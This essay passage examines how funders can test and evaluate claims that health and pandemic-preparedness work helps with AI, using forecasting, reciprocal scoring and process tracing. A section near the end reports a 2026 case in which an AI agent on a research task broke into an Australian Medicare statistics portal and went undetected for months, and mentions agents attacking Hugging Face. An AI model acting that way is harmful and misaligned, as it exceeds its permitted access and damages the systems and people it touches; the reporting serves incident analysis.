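*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives examples of old forecasts that show how much wording affects whether a forecast can be checked. One from 1972 put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The real figure was about 370, so the forecast was clearly too high. Another, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but the two sources that researchers later found had no figures for that year.

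Suppose the charity that sets up outbreak-response teams says that stronger health agencies will leave the government better prepared for AI. Nothing that happens in the next few years could contradict that. The charity could rewrite the claim as follows.

| Part | What the charity writes | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The national AI office borrows members of the response team for an exercise | Count a friendly meeting as success |
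| Threshold | At least two people, for at least five working days each | Count an afternoon's visit |
| Date | By 31 December 2028 | Ask for more time indefinitely |
| Source | The AI office's staffing records, read by somebody the charity doesn't pay | Mark its own work |
| Exception | The test is void if the government closes the AI office first | Invent other exceptions later |
| Consequence | The funder stops paying for the AI benefit | Carry on as before |

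The new claim is much narrower than the old one, and either can be true without the other. The team might give the AI office excellent advice by telephone and fail the test, or spend five days in an exercise and pass without contributing anything. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty in *Conditional Trees* when they turned experts' ideas into questions with definite answers. They checked each draft question for cases in which the answer would be yes although the expert's idea was wrong, or no although it was right.

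If nothing countable would measure the result adequately, the charity can name someone to judge it. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions asks whether, by 2030, the researcher Joe Carlsmith will be at least 90 per cent confident that an AI exists that fits his definition of an advanced, planning, strategically aware system. A panel of experts takes his place if he is unavailable. A funder could similarly ask a retired official to decide whether a response team's advice was useful, as long as both sides accept the official beforehand.

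### What a test is worth to a funder

In the invented case, the funder puts the chance that the government will use the team on an AI problem at 20 per cent. She will renew only if her estimate is above 15 per cent. With the likelihood ratio of 4 used earlier, the loan of staff has a 24 per cent chance of happening. Her estimate rises to 50 per cent if the loan happens and falls to about 10.5 per cent if it doesn't.

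**expected movement = 0.24 × 30 + 0.76 × 9.5 ≈ 14 percentage points**

The rises and falls in a funder's belief must cancel out on average, because if she expected the test to raise her belief, she should raise it before the test.

The change in her estimate is useful to her only if it can affect her decision. Suppose she set her 15 per cent threshold for renewing because the part of the grant that she pays for the sake of AI costs $150,000, and she would value the benefit at $1 million if the claim is true. Without the test she would renew, since her estimate is 20 per cent. With it, she would renew only if there is a loan. Renewing without the test is worth $50,000 to her on average. Waiting for the result gives her a 24 per cent chance of a renewal worth $350,000, or $84,000 on average. The test is therefore worth up to $34,000 to her, minus any loss from the delay. If her threshold were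 10 per cent, she would renew whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

In the earlier group of 100 teams, her rule would stop 76 grants, 8 of them wrongly, and renew 24, 12 of them wrongly. If 8 wrongly stopped grants are too many, she should look for an indicator that appears more reliably when the claim is true. She has to choose it before the results come in, because afterwards any charity that failed could claim to be one of the 8.

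### Looking for early events

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method that uses these estimates to find the early events that would most change a long-run forecast. The conditional trees it produces start from an "ultimate question". In the trial McCaslin and colleagues describe, the question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

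The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Each first estimated a probability for the ultimate question. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would greatly raise their estimate if it happened. Interviewees suggested several events, chose the best and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. They repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

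The team turned the results into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated:

**value of information = P(event) × D(if it happens) + P(no event) × D(if it doesn't)**

*D*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast would move. If a belief goes from *p* to *q*, then *D* = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). An event that would change the forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen gets a low value. McCaslin and colleagues then divide that value by the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question, which is the most anyone could learn. This gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the early event should remove on average. For the invented loan of staff, the share is about 16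 per cent.

The real questions scored much lower. The best one for the superforecasters was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. Its answer would remove 6.3 per cent of their uncertainty. The best question about events by 2030 reached 3.6 per cent. It was whether AI systems would do drastic things to ordinary people, such as freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year.

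These questions were still far more informative than the ones forecasters usually work on. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones. The comparison favours the method somewhat, since people who post questions on those sites are not trying to find the best clues about extinction. The superforecasters were also predicting how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the first questions come due in 2030.

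A charity can't expect to test *b*, the effect on the chance of catastrophe, by watching for early signs of catastrophe if the most informative event that 24 interviewees could think of for 2030 removes less than 4 per cent of the uncertainty about extinction. The loan of staff scores higher partly because its numbers are invented, but also because it concerns a much nearer question, whether the government will use the team. Trees are therefore more promising for the middle steps than for *b*. An interviewer could ask the charity which events by 2028, and then by 2030, would most change its belief that the AI office will use the team.

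She should also ask a sceptic, because if only the charity's supporters choose the indicator, success may convince only them. For the experts, who were mostly very worried about AI, the most informative question was whether there will still be no highly capable AI system that passes tests of alignment by 2070. Answering it would remove 14.7 per cent of their uncertainty, but only 0.4 per cent of the superforecasters'. A question about whether pathogens that could cause extinction will be feasible by 2030 would remove 0.2 per cent of the experts' uncertainty and 1.4 per cent of the superforecasters'. Only 11 experts and eight superforecasters gave estimates, so some of this may be noise. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports that the questions most informative to worried people and to sceptics were fairly distinct, so settling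 one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views.

The full method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and only one or two finished questions from each, which a mid-sized funder could manage. They also found that people often gave conditional forecasts that contradicted each other. Suppose someone gives an outcome a 5 per cent chance overall, but a 20 per cent chance if a certain event happens, and gives that event a 50 per cent chance. Those figures imply a 10 per cent chance that both happen, which is impossible because the two together can't be more likely than the outcome alone. An interviewer can catch such errors with a calculator during the interview.

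### Association and cause

The links in a conditional tree don't have to be causal, and an indicator can be useful without a causal link. For example, a loan of staff can be good evidence that the AI office values the response team even if the loan itself achieves nothing. But a funder who wants to know what her money will change needs a causal estimate, and a conditional forecast may get the direction of the effect wrong.

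Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with the example of mask mandates. Suppose a forecaster estimates how many Americans will die of COVID-19 with and without a mandate. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying, so she may forecast more deaths with a mandate even if she is sure that masks save lives.

Claims about the AI transition have the same problem. Governments will probably spend more on emergency teams after a frightening AI incident. A forecaster could therefore consistently say that catastrophe is more likely in cases where spending doubles, and that doubling the spending would reduce the risk. A critic who quoted only the first forecast could make the teams look harmful.

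Karger and colleagues instead ask for a forecast of deaths as things stand, and another assuming the government imposes the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. Imposing the policy immediately leaves no time for a worsening epidemic to bring it about. The difference between the two forecasts estimates the policy's effect. A funder of the response team could ask how likely the government would be to contain an AI emergency before 2032 if she renewed the team's grant tomorrow, and how likely if she ended it tomorrow.

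She will do only one of the two, so nobody will observe both outcomes. An ordinary forecasting contest pays people for being right, which is impossible here. Without some other reward, the forecasters have little reason to work hard or be honest.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues propose, replaces the missing outcome with other people's answers. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median answer, and the prize shrinks with the square of the prediction's error.

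The argument that rewarding forecasters for agreement produces honest work, rather than guesses at what is popular, depends on what each forecaster expects of the others. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They would win by all writing zero without thinking, all writing 100 million after a quick search, or all writing 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect that doing it themselves would lead to the same answer, their best plan is to do it too.

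Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best answer is then a weighted average:

**forecast = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)**

If the others have independent and unbiased information, her best estimate of their average is the same as her best estimate of the truth, so she reports it. A bigger prize gives her more reason to collect better information.

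Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten figures for the end of the month, including the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly promised some people a prize for accuracy, others a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest a prize drawn by lot. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's uncertainty, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. So the method can make people try about as hard as an ordinary contest does. But the questions were about the next few weeks, and everyone could look up plenty of data on them.

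The second trial was closer to the funder's problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies for 2020 in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Some of their rankings agreed with later research. For example, they ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a study of 114 areas in Europe also found that limits on large gatherings did little. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order above every other single policy. Later studies offer weaker support for that ranking, though Karger and colleagues point out that the order the forecasters were asked about was stricter than most real ones.

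The forecasters were much too optimistic about the epidemic. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 in 2021, but there had been almost 317,000 by the end of that September. Their ranking of policies could still be right. But two teams that read the same epidemiological models and newspapers can agree closely and both be wrong, and they would still score well under reciprocal scoring. A bias that everybody shares enters both estimates in the formula, so nobody improves their score by removing it.

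A forecaster also has reason to leave out what only she knows. Suppose she has heard that the response team's director is about to resign. If the other team hasn't, using the information will cost her money. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams find most things out. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent. That reasoning works for an article in an obscure language, but 50 outsiders may have no chance of hearing office gossip, and the fate of a small government team can depend on it.

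A funder can limit the danger by also asking the same people to forecast things that can later be checked, such as whether the team will keep its budget next year. The more accurate those forecasts are, the more trust their agreement about what would have happened without the grant deserves.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, has long encouraged its staff to attach predictions to the grants they recommend. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) examined the 743 of 2,850 predictions that staff had marked true or false by March 2022. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 per cent forecast of something that happens scores 0.09. The staff scored 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored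 by always answering 50 per cent.

They were good at judging their own uncertainty. Events mostly happened about as often as they predicted, except that they called only eight events more than 90 per cent likely, and just slightly more than half of those happened. They were much worse at telling in advance which predictions would come true. They scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 on this ability, which forecasters call resolution. Prieto reports his colleague Muehlhauser's tentative explanation that staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, without gathering much information. The invented case depends on this ability, since it assumes that somebody can tell a 60 per cent chance of a loan from a 15 per cent one.

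Actual performance may be worse than the score. The person who made a prediction usually marked it too, and could read an ambiguous result generously. One prediction gave an 80 per cent chance that "we will want to renew" the grant, an outcome the forecasters could bring about themselves. Another 487 predictions were overdue for marking and may differ from those that staff had marked. GiveWell reviewed 198 resolved forecasts out of the 660 it made between 2021 and 2023. It called its score reasonable but thought the exercise still needed a lot of work to be useful.

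Prieto found no clear sign that longer-range predictions were less accurate, but about half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13 per cent were for four years or more. Staff may also have made long-range predictions only about things that seemed predictable.

There is little evidence about how accurate forecasts are over longer periods. Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. The forecasts were vague and rarely came with probabilities, so confident errors can't be distinguished from cautious ones. Most studies also had no sensible standard of comparison. Tarsney cites one that found long-term technology forecasts less successful than random guesses, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned a follow-up, was not convinced by how the researchers defined a random guess. More recent evidence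 is slightly better. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Tetlock's team in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some types of question even 25 years ahead, though they were far less accurate than over two years.

AI has been harder to forecast than most subjects. According to Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, and experts' survey answers changed with the wording of the questions. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the typical expert on its panel was greatly underestimating the pace of AI progress.

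If the charity sets its date at 2032 because experts expect a slow transition, and the transition comes in 2030, even a well-written test will produce its result too late to be used. Convergence Analysis recommends comparing plans across several possible futures, such as one where human-level AI is five years away and one where it is twenty. A funder who does this will prefer indicators due within a year or two, because they are useful in both futures. Forecasters also have the best chance of predicting these indicators correctly.

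### When money depends on the result

A charity that loses $150,000 if nobody borrows its staff has a strong reason to make sure someone does. It could ask a friend in the AI office to invite two of them for a week, which would meet every condition of the rewritten claim without showing whether the government wants their help.

Suppose, in the example of 100 invented teams, that charities arrange a loan in half of the 76 cases where none would have happened. Now 62 teams lend staff instead of 24, and the claim is true of 16 of the 62. Seeing a loan should then raise the funder's belief to only 26 per cent, instead of 50. She would renew 62 grants, 46 of them for teams that the government will never use. A missing loan would still lower her belief to 10.5 per cent, but she would see that half as often.

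She can make the indicator harder to fake by choosing one that costs the other side money. An AI office that pays the borrowed staff's salaries from its own budget probably wants them. She could also list five indicators in advance and draw lots at the end to decide which two to check, so that a charity would have to fake all five to be sure of passing. The simplest protection is to ask the AI office, after the exercise, whether it has requested the same people again.

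Funders bend the rules too. A grant officer who has worked with a charity for two years will find it easy to believe that the minister was to blame, and she may feel that stopping would waste what she has already spent. If the funder published the rule at the start, she has to break it openly, and outsiders can see how often that happens. The rule can allow a good excuse, as Popper did, if it comes with a new, dated prediction. It should also limit how many times a charity may do this, because otherwise a charity that fails in 2028 can promise 2030, and then 2032.

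The rule should end only the funding that depended on the claim being tested. A response team that nobody borrows for AI work may still be excellent at finding outbreaks. The funder would withdraw the $150,000 she was paying for the AI benefit and judge the rest of the grant by how quickly the team finds disease. If the charity replies that it can't survive without the $150,000, either its health work costs more than it had told her or it was spending the money for the AI benefit on something else.

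## Judging past work after the fact

Few charities have written down a dated prediction of how their work will help with AI, so for most existing work it is too late to set the test in advance. Evaluators can still start from something that happened and ask whether the work contributed to it. By the end of 2026 they had a few events to try this on, including the founding of an AI safety body in Britain and an AI agent's breach of an Australian government website.

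### Tests for a single case

An evaluator who uses process tracing lists the possible explanations of a result and works out what evidence each would have left behind. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests of such evidence, two of which are the most useful. A hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. Failing to find it nearly rules the claim out, but finding it proves little, because it might well exist even if the claim were false. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would hardly ever exist if the claim were false. Finding it nearly confirms the claim, but failing to find it proves little, because such evidence is usually missing even when a claim is true.

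Suppose a health official says that her memo led the government's AI office to adopt a 24-hour reporting rule, and an evaluator initially gives her claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: the office had her memo before it wrote the rule | 98% | 40% | 71% | 3% |
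| Smoking gun: an email tells the drafters to copy her second page | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed a related method, contribution analysis, around 2000 for programmes that are only one influence among many. The evaluator sets out the theory of change, collects evidence for each step, considers what else could have produced the result, and writes an account of the programme's part in it. She then shows the account to people likely to dispute it and looks for more evidence where it is weakest. The evaluator usually concludes that the programme contributed without estimating how much, which a funder choosing between projects also needs to know.

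### The Vaccine Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

In April 2020 the British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce to buy COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, became its chair in May and reported directly to the prime minister. That December, Britain became the first Western country to begin vaccinating people.

Three years later Britain also moved quickly on AI. In April 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Over six months later, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models and is now called the AI Security Institute. If the Vaccine Taskforce helped Britain do this, that would be an instance of *t*, the step in which people use a gain from other work on an AI problem.

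The claim that the vaccine taskforce "helped" is too vague to test. Two narrower claims are that officials modelled the AI taskforce on it, and that this got the institute running sooner.

The first claim passes a hoop test. When the government announced the new body in April 2023, it presented the Vaccine Taskforce as the model. But the vaccine programme was one of the few parts of Britain's pandemic response that most people admired, so a press office had reason to mention it even if the designers had not used it as a model. If the chance of the government citing the taskforce is 90 per cent when the claim is true and 40 per cent when it is false, an evaluator who first gave the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that to 69 per cent.

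The two bodies also had similar structures. In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the AI taskforce, and he too reported directly to the prime minister. Outside investors rarely have that reporting line in the British civil service. If a match this close is twice as likely when officials were copying as when they were not, the probability that they were copying rises from 69 to about 82 per cent. The true figure should be a little lower, because the citation and the structure are not fully independent evidence.

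There is less evidence that staff or powers carried over from the Vaccine Taskforce to the AI taskforce. The government had moved the Vaccine Taskforce's work to other health and science bodies in 2022, so it no longer existed as a unit in 2023. The AI taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, had led a COVID strategy team in the Cabinet Office, which was a different part of the pandemic response. He came to the job from the prime minister's private office, which could explain his appointment just as well as his COVID work. The Vaccine Taskforce could offer manufacturers large contracts, and a small panel of ministers approved its purchases quickly. The AI taskforce had little to buy from AI companies and no legal power over them, so it had to ask them for access to their models.

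An internal paper that copied the vaccine team's rules for hiring or approving spending would be strong evidence that the AI taskforce drew on that team's work. Governments rarely put such papers in press releases, so their absence from the public announcements is only weak evidence against it. An evaluator with access to the files could settle the question with fairly little work, and could also count how many of the AI taskforce's first civil servants had worked on vaccines.

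The second claim, about speed, has stronger rival explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI became a leading news story within weeks. Rishi Sunak, who had become prime minister the month before ChatGPT's release, took a personal interest. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety for the autumn. The institute opened at that summit, so officials had a public deadline that would have hurried them whichever model they followed.

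| What needs explaining | Vaccine Taskforce | Sunak's interest | Attention after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain acted in 2023, not 2021 | Explains nothing, since the model was available from 2020 | Explains part | Explains most |
| It chose a taskforce with an outside chair | Explains most | Explains part | Explains nothing |
| The institute opened within about six months | May explain part | Explains much, through the summit | Explains part |
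| Other countries soon founded similar institutes | Explains nothing | Explains part, through the summit | Explains most |

Other countries offer a rough comparison. The United States announced its own AI safety institute in the same week as Britain, but it had also run a crash vaccine programme, so it can't show what happens without one. Japan is a better comparison because its vaccination campaign started slowly. It opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, about three months after Britain. Public attention and the summit were evidently enough to produce an institute, though a new institute may have far less money and fewer staff than Britain's had.

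On this evidence, the Vaccine Taskforce very probably shaped the form of the AI taskforce. There is a roughly even chance that it saved any time, and any saving was more likely weeks or a few months than years. The public evidence that an idea carried over is much clearer than the evidence that staff, powers or procedures did.

The Vaccine Taskforce had influence through its reputation, a less familiar route than the one most charities describe. An evaluator who counted surviving teams would have missed this influence and put *s* at zero, since the unit had closed. But a charity that trains epidemiologists can't use this result as evidence for its own work. The government built the taskforce during an emergency, and officials copied it because it had visibly succeeded. A preparedness project can rarely show such success before a disaster.

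### The break-in at the Medicare portal

The AI incidents of 2026 are a more direct check on existing capacity, because in several of them AI agents got into systems that ordinary security staff were already defending. In June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending in an internal test broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent read internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

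The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the sequence of events in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
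| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI detected the breach, but late. It had begun searching its records for misbehaviour by its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has some reason to say that because it is under criticism for its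 delay, but the government's account is consistent with it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

This is a failed hoop test for the claim that Services Australia's existing defences would detect an AI agent inside this portal. The agent got in on 19 June, and nobody at the agency is known to have noticed in the 83 days before the email.

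After the email, the agency's older capacity did help. The agency had an inbox for outsiders who find security flaws, a security centre staffed around the clock, and testers who could confirm the weakness. It had set these up to deal with ordinary hackers, and staff used them on an AI incident, so the transfer step succeeded. Staff took the portal offline about four days after they read the email.

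That response could do little by then. The portal stayed online for about 88 days after the break-in, and only the last five and a half came after OpenAI's message. An instant reaction from the agency would have shortened the period by about 6 per cent. OpenAI could have shortened it by a month by writing as soon as it recorded the incident. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI explained the delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later accepted that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

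The response also shows the limits of cybersecurity skills. Staff treated the breach as an ordinary incident, rated it low in impact, and concentrated on confirming and closing the hole. On 19 September, a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security replied that it had not, because staff had first focused on checking and fixing the problem. That was sensible cybersecurity practice, but AI specialists were also needed to examine how an agent without normal safeguards came to attack a government site and where else it had been, and they heard nothing for nine days.

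The harm was small, perhaps partly because an older precaution kept the statistics portal, which held aggregated data, separate from the main Medicare system. This may have protected patients more than anything the security team did in September. It is hard to be sure, since the agent was looking for statistics and may never have tried to reach patient records.

Hugging Face did better at detection. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage of it, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. That attack involved hundreds of agents and was probably much easier to notice, so the two cases aren't a fair comparison of defenders.

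### A weakness named the year before

In 2025 Gandhi and colleagues had listed poor cybersecurity practice across the Australian government among the country's weaknesses. The Medicare portal breach seems to support their assessment, but they did not forecast a breach, and this report made the comparison after the outcome was known.

One match of this kind is weak evidence. If 85 per cent of governments have the same weakness, even a worthless assessment has an 85 per cent chance of having named it in whichever country suffers a breach. If a good assessment would have named it 95 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Someone who gave the assessment a 50 per cent chance of being useful should then raise that to 53 per cent.

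An earlier audit is more relevant because it examined the agency itself. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office reviewed how Services Australia and AUSTRAC, which fights financial crime, managed cyber incidents. Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported that the audit found the arrangements at both agencies "partly effective" and neither agency well placed to keep services running or recover after a major attack. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. An evaluator could check which of them it had carried out by June 2026, and whether any would have led somebody to monitor the portal.

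Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with the institute's site appeared "entirely normal" and reached only public information. A national score can't explain why the same agent, on the same task, got into one Australian site and not the other. The age of the system might explain it, since the Medicare portal was a legacy system, but nobody outside the investigation knows how hard the agent tried at the first site.

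OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Researchers could get better evidence by asking each organisation whether it had noticed the agent before OpenAI contacted it, then comparing the answers with security audits from before 2026. If organisations with better audit results had noticed no more often than the rest, that would count against the claim that ordinary cybersecurity work helps with rogue agents. The sample would still leave out organisations whose defences stopped an agent so effectively that OpenAI had no incident to report.

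The official inquiries have not yet explained the failure. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, notes that the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review on 10 November but did not release the findings behind them. The review recommended that the government "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting by AI companies, but CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia will make such reporting mandatory.

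The government's remedies address two different problems. Compulsory reporting would address the weeks in which OpenAI knew and Australia did not. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that in late September the government also ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems. That review would address the weakness of the portal. Guidance from the Department of Home Affairs supports the second approach. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department told agencies to respond to AI-assisted attacks by fixing long-neglected basics, and said they don't need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves. If that advice is right, ordinary cybersecurity work helps a good deal with AI, but the Medicare case shows only what happened where such work was lacking.

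An evaluator could also use the 18 recommendations in a process-tracing test of Watney's advice to have proposals ready before a shock. This would mean comparing the recommendations with what policy groups had published before June and looking for unusual details that appear in both.

### Reviewing grants years later

Funders could apply the same methods to their own past grants, though few have done so in public. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere published *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?*, an evaluation of 23 grants from a fund that supports work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, much of it on AI. Roughly half the grants had gone as well as expected or better, and about a quarter had disappointed or failed. He found very little information on the remaining quarter.

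Because the outcomes of a quarter of the grants are unknown, the share that succeeded could be anywhere from just under half to nearly three quarters. It is probably closer to the low end, because people who finish a successful project tend to publish it. Success was also judged against what the funder had hoped for, so a modest project could beat expectations. The review could show whether a grantee had produced good research, but not whether the research made a catastrophe less likely.

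A standing evaluator could do such reviews regularly, as GiveWell does for global health. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, contributors mostly doubted that this would work. One argued that any evaluation would rely on the evaluator's unstated assumptions about the world, so donors can do little better than judge people's track records and reasoning. A biosecurity researcher replied that a project's early steps give feedback. The sceptic accepted part of this but pointed to the guesses that remain. To work out how far detecting viruses better would lower risk, someone has to estimate whether the next catastrophic pandemic will come from a known pathogen, and how much early warning would reduce the damage.

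Another contributor, who helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, thought even rough numbers were better than none. He tried out a unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the chance of an AI catastrophe. If a campaign for AI regulation has a 4 per cent chance of success, and the law would lower the risk by one percentage point, the campaign is worth 0.04 × 0.01, or 400 microdooms. He estimated that a year's research by an average graduate of one AI safety training programme was worth about 1.6. He called both estimates terrible, and added that a badly designed law could instead raise the risk by five points. The campaign would then be worth minus 2,000 microdooms. His critic feared that donors who knew less about the subject would accept such figures without question.

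Judging past work also faces obstacles unrelated to evidence. A few large funders supply most of the money and can make their own inquiries. The best organisations usually get funded anyway, so a recommendation would change little. People in the field are friendly with one another, which discourages candid criticism, and those able to judge the work would often rather do such work themselves. One contributor reviewed AI safety organisations annually for many years. He found the reviewing painful and could rarely tell whom it had helped, though some donors told him, sometimes years later, that it had helped them.

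Non-AI charities may be easier to evaluate. One contributor suggested that an evaluator works best when organisations have a track record, offer something stable enough for a review to stay valid for several years, and could use more money. Many global health and animal charities meet those conditions. An evaluator could therefore report whether their gains last and whether anyone has used them on AI, without estimating the effect on catastrophe. One risk raised in the same discussion is that money might then shift towards whatever is easiest to measure. One contributor proposed instead that each organisation publish its own estimate and assumptions, so that donors could replace the numbers they disagree with. A later reviewer could also compare the estimate with the result.

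### Hindsight and forgotten failures

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it ended, but gave different groups different endings. People tended to judge that the ending they were told was the one to expect from the facts. They still did this when asked to ignore what they knew about the outcome.

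People can make the same mistake with the Medicare breach. Anyone who reads the 2024 audit now will notice every sentence that seems to predict it. An evaluator can reduce the problem by removing the names from audits of ten agencies, one of which later suffered a breach, and asking security experts to rank the agencies by risk. If the experts don't rank the breached agency near the top, the audit gave less warning than it now seems to. A high ranking in a single case would still be weak evidence, because experts ranking at random would put that agency in the top three 30 per cent of the time.

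Evaluators also tend to start from successes. They are likely to choose the Vaccine Taskforce because it did well and officials later praised it. In the same months, the British government set up NHS Test and Trace to find people who had caught the virus and warn their contacts, with a budget of £37 billion over two years. In March 2021 a parliamentary committee found no clear evidence of how effective it had been. Test and Trace also trained staff and built data systems, but few people would think of looking for its influence on AI policy. Any estimate of how often pandemic work influences AI policy should include it, whether it had no influence or taught officials what to avoid.

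The same bias affects a charity that presents its best case. Suppose a funder made 200 grants for health agencies, and one former grantee went on to design a country's AI reporting rule. Even if process tracing confirms the story, it shows only that *t* was above zero for one grant. The funder would learn more by drawing 30 of the 200 grants at random and tracing each with equal care. If 10 per cent of the 200 had carried over to AI, the chance of finding none in the sample would be only about 3 per cent, so finding none would be good reason to put *t* below 10 per cent.
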